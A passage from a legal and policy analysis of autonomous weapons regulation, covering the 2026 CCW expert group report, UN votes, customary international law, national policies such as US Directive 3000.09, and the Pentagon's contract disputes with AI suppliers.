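| Manufacture and transfer | States "shall refrain" from both if a weapon cannot comply with IHL | Removed by the chair on 3 September |
| Predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability | Not mentioned | Removed, after later drafts had included them |

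The chair's phrase for the purpose comes from the CCW's preamble. When the United States proposed similar wording, Norway took it to include human rights law as far as that applies in war. If the chair's phrase is read the same way, the report leaves more room for the right-to-life argument than Human Rights Watch's summary suggests.

Removing the references to design and development leaves a bigger gap. Designers decide whether the radar hunter has a radio link, and it is too late to add one once a commander receives the munition. Parties to Additional Protocol I must still review new weapons under Article 36, but the report no longer includes guidance that designers should build in what users will need.

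The loss of "predictability" is less serious than it looks because, according to the chair, the report still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances, which is much of what the word meant. The word "reliability" was removed late. On 3 September, Armenia was still welcoming the draft's safeguards on reliability.

Campaigners and some governments blamed what happened in the last hours of the talks. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute. The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, a Reuters report, says Washington had sought flexibility on several points, including how people exercise judgement. But a deletion from a non-binding report does not repeal a rule found elsewhere. If Article 57 already requires a commander to understand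 a weapon before using it, that duty has not changed since August.

### Whether the report settles what the rules mean

The report is not binding, but it could still be an agreement about what the rules on attack mean. The obstacle is that many parties to Additional Protocol I, which contains most of those rules, had no part in the consensus. The Protocol has more than 170 parties and the CCW has 128, so at least forty of the Protocol's parties were not among the states whose consensus counted. Egypt, for example, has ratified the Protocol but only signed the CCW. Some states that did join the consensus, including the United States, Israel and Türkiye, are not parties to the Protocol. An endorsement by the CCW's Review Conference, which the group recommended, would not change this. At most, the report is evidence of how a large number of the Protocol's parties interpret it, and of how the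 CCW's parties understand the rules that bind them all as customary law.

Delegations also disagreed about the legal effect of the text. According to the United Nations transcript for 3 September, Portugal told the group that it was not "codifying or developing new international law", and France said that the text was not a treaty. Shortly before the adoption, Türkiye said that the references to control and human judgement set no legal standard beyond existing IHL, according to another United Nations transcript. Türkiye added that accepting the word "must" in various paragraphs did not mean acknowledging settled custom, and called the text a "technical reference". Australia told the group that exercising control and human judgement is a means of complying with IHL, not a distinct legal obligation.

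These statements make it very hard to argue that the report created a duty of human control. The report may still have recognised an existing duty, since restating a duty does not create a new one. According to the United Nations transcript of the debate on control, the ICRC finds such a duty in existing law. It holds that people must control an autonomous weapon's effects in each attack, because existing rules require users to anticipate, direct and limit those effects. It does not think IHL always requires direct control over the weapon itself. Denmark took a similar view, saying that IHL has no explicit rule on human judgement and control, but that using an autonomous weapon always requires some human involvement to comply with the existing rules.

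A means of compliance can also be harder to distinguish from a duty than Australia's statement suggests. Suppose the law sets a minimum hourly wage but does not mention records. An employer with low-paid staff on irregular shifts cannot comply reliably without recording their hours, so in practice it must record them, whether on paper or with a card reader. An employer who pays everyone several times the minimum does not need to record hours. Human control may work the same way. If a state cannot comply with the rules on attack without human control, it must have human control, though the law may leave the form open and some attacks may need very little.

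Even the states most resistant to a separate rule came close to accepting this. Israel called judgement and control only "possible means" of supporting compliance, but it opened its proposed paragraph for the report by stating that both "are needed". The United States listed three things as always necessary under the IHL rules on attack: a responsible chain of command and control, an assessment of the weapon's anticipated effects, and measures that limit civilian harm. Russia, which opposes new restrictions, called human control an important element in ensuring compliance and wanted states to choose its forms for themselves.

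States with very different policies thus seem to agree that people must assess and limit what an autonomous weapon will do. Their agreement helps rebut the claim that the law regulates only results. But it adds little to what Article 57 already supports, and it does not settle how long before a strike the assessment may take place or whether anyone must be able to stop the weapon afterwards. States that had studied the subject for a decade offered competing sentences on those points at the last session, which is good evidence that they did not share an understanding.

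### The 2026 vote and customary law

The following month, in October 2026, a much larger group of states voted on autonomous weapons in the First Committee, where all UN members discuss disarmament. The committee approved a resolution calling for negotiations on rules for these weapons. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reports that 163 states voted for it and that the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against. About 25 members abstained or did not vote. The vote is formally a recommendation to the full General Assembly, which usually votes on the committee's drafts in December.

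General Assembly resolutions on such matters do not make law, but depending on their wording, they can be evidence of what states believe the law to be. The 2026 resolution calls for negotiations, so a vote for it shows that a state wants rules, not that it believes it is already bound by one. The preamble to General Assembly resolution 80/57 does state the law, reaffirming that nobody may use a weapon that cannot be used in compliance with IHL. Israel and Türkiye could accept this rule about compliance without accepting a rule on human control.

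The International Court of Justice considered a similar record in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. Year after year, large majorities in the General Assembly had asked states to conclude a convention prohibiting the use of those weapons. The Court took this as a sign that a very large part of the international community wanted a prohibition, but not as proof that customary law already contained one, because some states still relied on deterrence. Few states were opposed in 2026, but they included the United States, Russia and Israel, whose armed forces a rule would affect more than most.

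The practice of armed forces has not made human control a rule of customary law. Most autonomous weapons in use have an operator who can step in, but this does not by itself show that states believe the law requires one. Armed forces may keep an operator because they do not trust the software or do not want to lose an expensive weapon, just as the states in the 1969 case may have drawn equidistant boundaries because it was convenient. There is also no common standard for how much an operator must know or do. If a custom of human control did begin to form, Türkiye could cite its statement of September 2026 as an early objection, provided that it kept objecting.

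Custom therefore supports a separate duty of human control even less than the September report does. Lawyers can still argue just as strongly that the existing customary duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution require some human judgement, but they have to base that argument on the duties themselves.

### Why states disagree about a treaty

Support for negotiations has grown fast, although the figures come from campaigners and refer to different statements. Stop Killer Robots (2025) counted 42 states that called in September 2025 for negotiations based on the rolling text. By August 2026 the number was over 70, including 66 of the CCW's parties, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). After the September session, Human Rights Watch counted 76, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties, a majority. At the Review Conference in November, more than 95 countries spoke in favour of a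 treaty, according to A News, citing Stop Killer Robots.

States that want a treaty give several reasons. Austria wants legal clarity because it fears that many national interpretations will undermine the law. Bangladesh worries that phrases such as "can limit" make essential safeguards optional. Sri Lanka considers "indirect" control a loophole that would let machines attack without anyone supervising them in real time. Panama cites a moral red line and the need to know who is responsible if a weapon commits a war crime. An Amnesty International director quoted by Human Rights Watch (2026) wants rules before the weapons become entrenched in military practice. Delay also carries a legal risk, since a court could later cite that practice as evidence against a customary rule.

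Other states consider existing law sufficient. Israel says so explicitly, and Russia sees no convincing argument for new restrictions. Russia also claims that autonomous weapons have big advantages, which could reduce the kind of harm IHL exists to prevent. These states can point to the variety of weapons and situations. A time limit suited to the radar hunter would make no sense for a naval gun that must wait for days and then fire within seconds. China welcomed the September report and supports developing rules within the CCW, but it too found the draft's limits on scale, duration and area too restrictive.

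The claim that existing law suffices would be stronger if states agreed on what it requires. In the same debate, Israel denied that IHL requires a human determination, while Norway insisted that a determination made before activation would not always be enough. Both can call existing law sufficient only because they read it differently. Austria's worry about national interpretations is therefore well founded. A treaty would not necessarily remove the problem, because negotiators could reproduce the disagreement in a vague article, much as they did in the September report.

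Some governments accept common guidance so long as it does not bind them. The United States and Russia favour national guidelines over binding international rules, according to The Straits Times. Türkiye wants any document to remain a framework that records where states agree, and it stressed that nothing in the report should restrict legitimate research or oblige states to share source code. Guidelines are easier to revise as the technology changes. Governments may also accept more detail in an unenforceable text, although the non-binding text lost much of its detail in the September talks.

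The Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ended early on 21 November with a compromise between these groups. The GGE will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument on how IHL applies to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. In 2028 it is to recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol to the CCW. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026, but his disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the path to one was "still open", according to A News. The ICRC regretted the outcome as a missed opportunity.

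Because the CCW works by consensus, a single state can block a binding protocol. Supporters could take the issue to the General Assembly, which decides by vote, or negotiate among themselves, as the supporters of the Mine Ban Treaty did in 1997. They would get a stronger text that way, but probably without several of the states most likely to use the weapons.

### Whether asking for a rule concedes that none exists

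Defenders of autonomous weapons can use the campaign for a treaty against its supporters by arguing that 163 states would not have asked for negotiations if human control were already law. The Court's use of the nuclear resolutions in 1996 gives this argument some authority.

The usual reply is that states often use treaties to write down existing law. In the Genocide Convention of 1948, the parties "confirm" that genocide is a crime under international law, and nobody infers that it was lawful before then. Additional Protocol I of 1977 codified the principle of distinction, which had long been customary law. States may want an existing duty in writing because it is vague, some governments deny it, or soldiers need a more exact rule than a principle.

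The reply holds for part of what supporters want. The ICRC's position that users must be able to anticipate and limit a weapon's effects is a reading of existing law, and a treaty could confirm it. But the ICRC also wants states to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, and to prohibit those that target people. Existing IHL allows attacks on objects that become military through use, such as a hotel full of troops, and it does not expressly require that a person aim at each soldier. A treaty with these limits would therefore change the law for most weapons it covered. Supporters can say that the law already requires some human control and still admit that much of the treaty would be new, but they weaken their case if they describe all of it as a codification of existing law.

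The GGE's chair faced this problem in practice on 3 September, over the paragraph about manufacturing and transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty. They would have accepted "should", but that risked weakening obligations that states already have. He deleted the paragraph and left the matter for future negotiations. The deletion shows that delegates could not agree on a verb, but it is weak evidence about whether the duty exists. The paragraphs missing from the September report are likewise weak evidence of what states rejected.

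If states adopt a protocol after 2028, it will bind only those that join it. The United States and Russia could decline to join, and the older rules would still determine whether their attacks were lawful, unless enough states, including those that use such weapons, came to treat the protocol's standard as customary law.

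## What the missing rule leaves states and armed forces free to do

Without a binding protocol, each government decides for itself what human control involves, as long as its forces verify targets, weigh the expected civilian harm and take feasible precautions. Two armies that buy the radar hunter, for example, could each write their own rules for using it.

| Choice | First army | Second army |
|---|---|---|
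| Who counts as in control | The commander who orders the launch | An operator who follows the flight |
| When that person decides | Before launch | Just before the strike |
| What they know | This morning's intelligence report | The same report and live pictures from a scout drone |
| How long they have | As long as the planning takes | About a minute |
| Which weapons the rules cover | Only those the army classes as autonomous | Every weapon that homes in on a target |
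| Who checks | The army's own lawyers | Lawyers, senior officials and a parliamentary committee |

Either army could lawfully send the munition over empty desert. Near a town, the duty of precaution would push the first army towards the second army's rules, because an attacker with a scout drone has to use it where feasible. But IHL does not require either army to adopt one set of rules or the other as its standing policy, and no outside body would learn which it had chosen. The second army's rules are not safer in every respect, since an operator with one minute to approve a strike may think less carefully than a commander who spent the morning planning it.

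### The American directive

The United States has one of the most detailed national policies, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. The department issued the first version in November 2012, before the CCW's parties began discussing the subject. The directive requires weapons to be designed so that their users can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) notes that this phrase has lacked a clear definition. The vagueness is deliberate, and a 2018 US government paper called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right amount of judgement may vary between weapons, types of warfare and even the functions of a single weapon. People must decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but they don't have to steer it or approve each target.

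The directive is much more specific about testing. Developers must show that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who is trying to defeat it, and that it finishes its engagements within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot stay within those limits, it must stop or ask an operator. If the way a weapon operates changes, for instance through machine learning, it must be tested again.

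An autonomous weapon needs approval from senior officials in addition to the ordinary legal review. Two under secretaries of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development, and a slightly different group must approve it before troops receive it. The deputy secretary may waive the senior officials' review in cases of "urgent military need", and a recent law requires the department to tell Congress about any waiver.

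The radar hunter would need the senior review because it chooses its own targets. The directive does not apply to mines at all, and it exempts a ship's gun that shoots down missiles under a crew's supervision. It also exempts "semi-autonomous" weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. These include missiles that lock on after launch, provided the crew's procedures make it likely that the seeker will detect only the chosen targets. A munition much like the radar hunter might be exempt if its makers intended it only for short flights over places where a scout had just seen a radar. That is reasonable while crews follow the procedure, but the same hardware could search a whole province if they didn't follow it.

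None of this rules out any type of weapon. When the department released the 2023 version, an official quoted by Breaking Defense, a trade news site, said that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". In 2026, however, a Pentagon official said the department maintains in the directive that a human operator "has always been in the loop" when forces use autonomous capabilities, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. That may be American practice, but the directive does not require it. It defines autonomous weapons as those that engage targets without further human intervention, and sets out how to get them approved.

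The policy is also under revision. On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the department 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the text every year. It is unclear whether the department met the 3 September deadline. The memorandum requires military AI to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor a system and correct it as needed. An updated directive could turn this into a stricter standard than appropriate judgement, since nobody can correct a munition whose radio link the enemy has jammed. It could instead accept a software fix after the flight as sufficient correction.

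Two months earlier the military had revised its doctrine on choosing targets without publishing the new text. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, describes a chapter on the future that envisages moving from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine warns against relying on AI without human oversight and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but provides none. The chapter forecasts this change rather than ordering it, and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Still, the change would replace a person who must approve each attack with one who can stop it, and the word "appropriate" is vague enough to allow either arrangement.

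Congress may define the phrase. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence act that would require covered systems to allow human supervision, let people intervene or stop them, and record how they select targets. Liang reports that the House version is less specific and defers more to the Pentagon. In mid-November Congress still had to negotiate and pass a common text, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Michael Horowitz proposed an influential standard of control with Paul Scharre in 2015 and later led work on the 2023 directive. He told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the update, but that a law on the human role in decisions to use force could make a difference.

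### What a narrow definition leaves out

In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, reported that international forums had no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. The GGE has since adopted its characterisation, but governments remain free to use a different one in their own policies. A government that renounces autonomous weapons therefore gives up only those that its own definition covers.

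In April 2018 China called for a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. Its paper for the GGE that year listed five features of these weapons, and in 2022 China used much the same list to describe "unacceptable" ones. Such weapons carry a lethal payload, operate without human intervention or control throughout a task, cannot be stopped once they have started, kill regardless of circumstances, and learn in ways that take them beyond what people expect. From the wording, a weapon seems to need all five features to count. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, and its indiscriminate effects would already make it unlawful, so the ban would restrict China very little.

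France makes a similar promise. Its armed forces minister, Florence Parly, said in 2019 that France would not entrust life-and-death decisions to a machine acting fully autonomously and beyond any human control. The ministry's ethics committee explained in 2021 that a "fully" autonomous weapon could change its own rules of operation without human supervision. It thought "partially" autonomous weapons could be acceptable if commanders set the rules for their use and remained responsible. Many of the weapons France calls partially autonomous would be autonomous under the ICRC's definition.

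Britain once used a definition of autonomous weapons that covered none of its own. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the Ministry of Defence instead requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This involvement can mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its operating limits in advance. The requirement covers far more weapons than the French or Chinese promise but is less strict. In 2023 a House of Lords committee asked the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, but the government declined.

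| State | Wording | Consequence for the radar hunter |
|---|---|---|
| United States | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" (2023) | Permitted after senior review, even without a reliable radio link, if tests show that it keeps to the commander's limits |
| United Kingdom | "Context-appropriate human involvement" (2022) | Permitted if the limits set before launch suit the place |
| France | No "fully" autonomous weapons (2021) | Counts as partially autonomous, because a commander defines its mission |
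| China | Five features of "unacceptable" weapons (2022) | Not unacceptable, but "acceptable" only while people can suspend it |

The Chinese policy leaves a gap between acceptable and unacceptable weapons. Once the enemy jams the radar-hunting weapon's communications link, nobody can suspend it, so it no longer qualifies as acceptable. But it also lacks several features of an unacceptable weapon, since it attacks only targets that match its profile and does not learn during its mission.

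A definition can also be too narrow about what the weapon is. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, argues that people still look for autonomy in the drone or munition, when software above it may combine sensor data, select targets and assign weapons to them. If a program picks twenty vehicles and sends a drone to each, neither the drones nor any person has selected the targets. CSIS would extend the American definition to any software agent that can select and engage targets once activated. The existing definition already covers the program and its drones together if it is read by function, so the proposal mainly prevents lawyers from examining each drone separately. But if an officer approves the twenty vehicles in a single click, the program counts as decision support under either reading.

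Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommends tightening the directive's terms because people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, supervised and fully autonomous weapons. Clearer terms would help officials identify which weapons need the senior review, but would not specify how much human judgement is appropriate.

### A contract for "all lawful purposes"

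A 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and its AI suppliers centered on the same uncertainty. On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Liang. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and in domestic mass surveillance. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, considered the technology too unreliable for such weapons and wanted humans to make the final decision to use force, NDTV reports. In February and March the Pentagon took what Liang calls unprecedented coercive action against the company. An appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, according to a headline shown beside C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

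Both sides had an arguable case. A commander can hardly depend on software that its supplier may switch off during an operation, and in a democracy elected governments, not companies, normally decide how the armed forces fight. But if the law sets no clear limit, a promise to obey the law does not add one, and a supplier that wants a limit has few ways to impose it except through its contract.

OpenAI agreed to terms that combine the two ideas, and published the main clause. Under it, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) may use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes", but may not let it direct autonomous weapons on its own if a law, a regulation or the department's own policy "requires human control".

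The value of that limit depends on whether anything requires human control. The directive requires human judgement, and the US government has explained that this does not mean manual control of the weapon. IHL has no general rule that mentions control. On the American reading, the condition may therefore never be met, in which case the clause would prohibit nothing. On the ICRC's reading, existing law requires people to control a weapon's effects in every attack. The clause would then always apply, but the department would already be under the same duty, so the clause would at most give OpenAI a contractual complaint about conduct that was already unlawful.

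OpenAI also claims that the contract locks in current law on autonomous weapons. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, argue that this appears to be wrong, based on the published wording, Supreme Court precedent and a leading treatise on contracts. If they are right, the department can change what its policy requires by rewriting its own directive, which the President has since ordered it to do. The published terms cite the directive by its January 2023 date, which gives OpenAI some support. But that version requires appropriate judgement, so even if the contract froze it, OpenAI would still have to show that this amounts to requiring control.

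OpenAI's technical arrangements are a firmer limit because they do not depend on what the law means. The company runs the model only in the cloud, with its own safety software, not on devices in the field. That keeps the model out of the radar hunter's onboard computer. It would not by itself stop a program in the cloud from choosing targets before launch, which is what CSIS worries about. Preventing that depends on whether OpenAI's classifiers would detect and block such use.

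Government policy may also restrict what a supplier can block. The June memorandum directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially change an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, though they may grant exceptions of up to a year. A law firm's analysis, Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*, interprets this as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. A supplier could still keep a safeguard that the government has approved, but the government would then be setting the limit.

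### Standards that crews set by habit

Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss think research on norms pays too much attention to public debate. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Changing Norms in International Relations* (2018), they argue that standards also emerge when people design, test and use weapons. If an armed force considers a certain amount of human supervision good enough, and others copy it, that amount comes to seem normal, even if no diplomat ever agreed to it. It may be less than the same governments promise in public.

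Their main evidence comes from air defence, where automation has a long history. In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), Bode and Tom Watts examined 28 air-defence systems and several accidents. They found that automation had gradually turned crews who tracked and engaged aircraft into supervisors who watch a screen and may approve or stop an engagement. Supervisors are supposed to catch the machine's mistakes, but they often have too little time or understand the system too poorly to do so.

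Two accidents during the invasion of Iraq in 2003 show how this happens. In March an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile. According to the British inquiry, the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and had learned in training to react quickly and trust the system. They also lacked communications equipment that would have given them a fuller picture of the airspace.

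In April another battery shot down a US Navy jet and killed its pilot. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the crew saw what looked like an incoming missile and received an order to make their launchers ready. When they did, the system fired immediately because it was in automatic mode, although no one had decided to shoot.

These cases are good evidence that a crew can be formally in control but have little influence on what happens. They are weaker evidence that automation makes air defence more dangerous overall, because a study of accidents does not show how often less automated crews would have made mistakes. Crews can also make mistakes when the automated system is correct. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system had recorded the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending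 towards them.

These habits have not become customary law, because there is little sign that governments saw the shrinking role of Patriot crews as a legal matter. Practice with weapons that shoot down missiles is also a poor guide to weapons that search for people.

Military habit can still affect how lawyers apply an unchanged rule. What counts as a feasible precaution, or as a reasonable commander's judgement, depends partly on what competent armed forces normally do. If most armies gave an operator ten seconds to approve a target, a lawyer could present fifteen seconds as unusually careful. Bode and Huelss are therefore right that practice can lower the standard before any state argues for lowering it.

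But judges do not have to accept common practice as good enough. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the court held that a whole industry could be careless. A court could say the same about armed forces, though few attacks ever come before a judge.

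### The human role in Ukraine and Iran

Armed forces are forming habits in Ukraine's drone war much faster than they did with air defence. CSIS estimates that drones carry out about 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides. A typical mission still needs a pilot for each drone, an operator watching sensors and signs of jamming, an engineer to prepare the payload, and a commander who decides whether to attack. Hitting one target with one small drone therefore takes three to six people. Software that recognises targets or helps with navigation is already routine, but a person still decides whether to strike in these missions.

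Ukrainian military intelligence examined captured examples of Russia's V2U drone and reported in June 2025 that it could search for and select targets by itself. CSIS calls the V2U fully autonomous and writes that Russia is already fielding such systems, but it writes in the same paper that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on the drone itself. The V2U can probably select targets, but how often it does so without a person having marked them first is unknown. Investigators can recover a computer from the wreckage and work out what it was able to do, but establishing what an operator chose before launch is much harder.

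During the American war with Iran in 2026, a strike went badly wrong even though people were almost certainly involved. It hit an elementary school beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base in Minab and killed an estimated 120 children, according to NDTV. NOTUS reports that the United States hit the school by mistake because the military had labelled it a military facility, reportedly based on outdated data. American forces reportedly used AI to help identify targets in that war, but neither report establishes that AI proposed this one, so the strike is not evidence about autonomous weapons. It does show that a person in the loop adds little protection if that person has only an old label to go on and no time or reason to question it.

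### Freedom to adapt and freedom from inspection

Leaving control unspecified has advantages. Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that a policy on this technology could be out of date after six months. A treaty that required a jam-resistant radio link, for instance, would have overlooked the drones that both sides in Ukraine now fly on a fibre-optic cable, which cannot be jammed and leaves the pilot in control. National policies can also go further than the GGE's consensus allows. The Pentagon wrote the American rules on testing without waiting for other countries to agree.

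But a government that sets such rules for itself can change them without anyone else's agreement, as the 90-day order shows, and rivalry gives it a reason to loosen them. The April doctrine mentions adversaries' progress in AI when it suggests that American forces may have to adopt completely autonomous systems. CSIS urges the United States to experiment now because Russia is learning from every engagement. If each government judges what is appropriate partly by what its enemies do, human control can weaken without any government openly deciding to accept less of it.

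Vague wording makes this hard to detect. Nobody can show that an army has fallen below "appropriate" judgement unless the army has said what it considers appropriate for the weapon. A weapons review under Article 36 might contain that information, but only a minority of states are known to have a regular review procedure, and they seldom publish the results. Britain, for example, has explained how it conducts reviews but does not normally release the findings. Some of this secrecy is justified, because an enemy who read the radar hunter's test results would learn how to fool it. But a government could still say whether a person must approve each target, or which officials reviewed the weapon, without revealing how the sensor works. It could also give the test results to a parliamentary committee in confidence.

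The Pentagon's six principles for responsible AI are guidance rather than binding rules, and a rare outside check suggests that its projects do not always follow them. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a report published on 14 October by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for the US Congress. The office surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. The sample was small, and some projects were at an early stage. Most of the officials had taken at least first steps to follow the principles.

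The Pentagon also has too few people to do the checking. The division that helps teach staff about the principles had permission to hire ten people in 2023, but as of February 2026 only three of those posts were filled, and the auditors thought the Pentagon unlikely to fill the rest. Liang adds that the Pentagon's proposed budget would cut funding for its operational testing office by two-thirds. Meanwhile, the department is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and field uncrewed systems quickly, and wants it operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).
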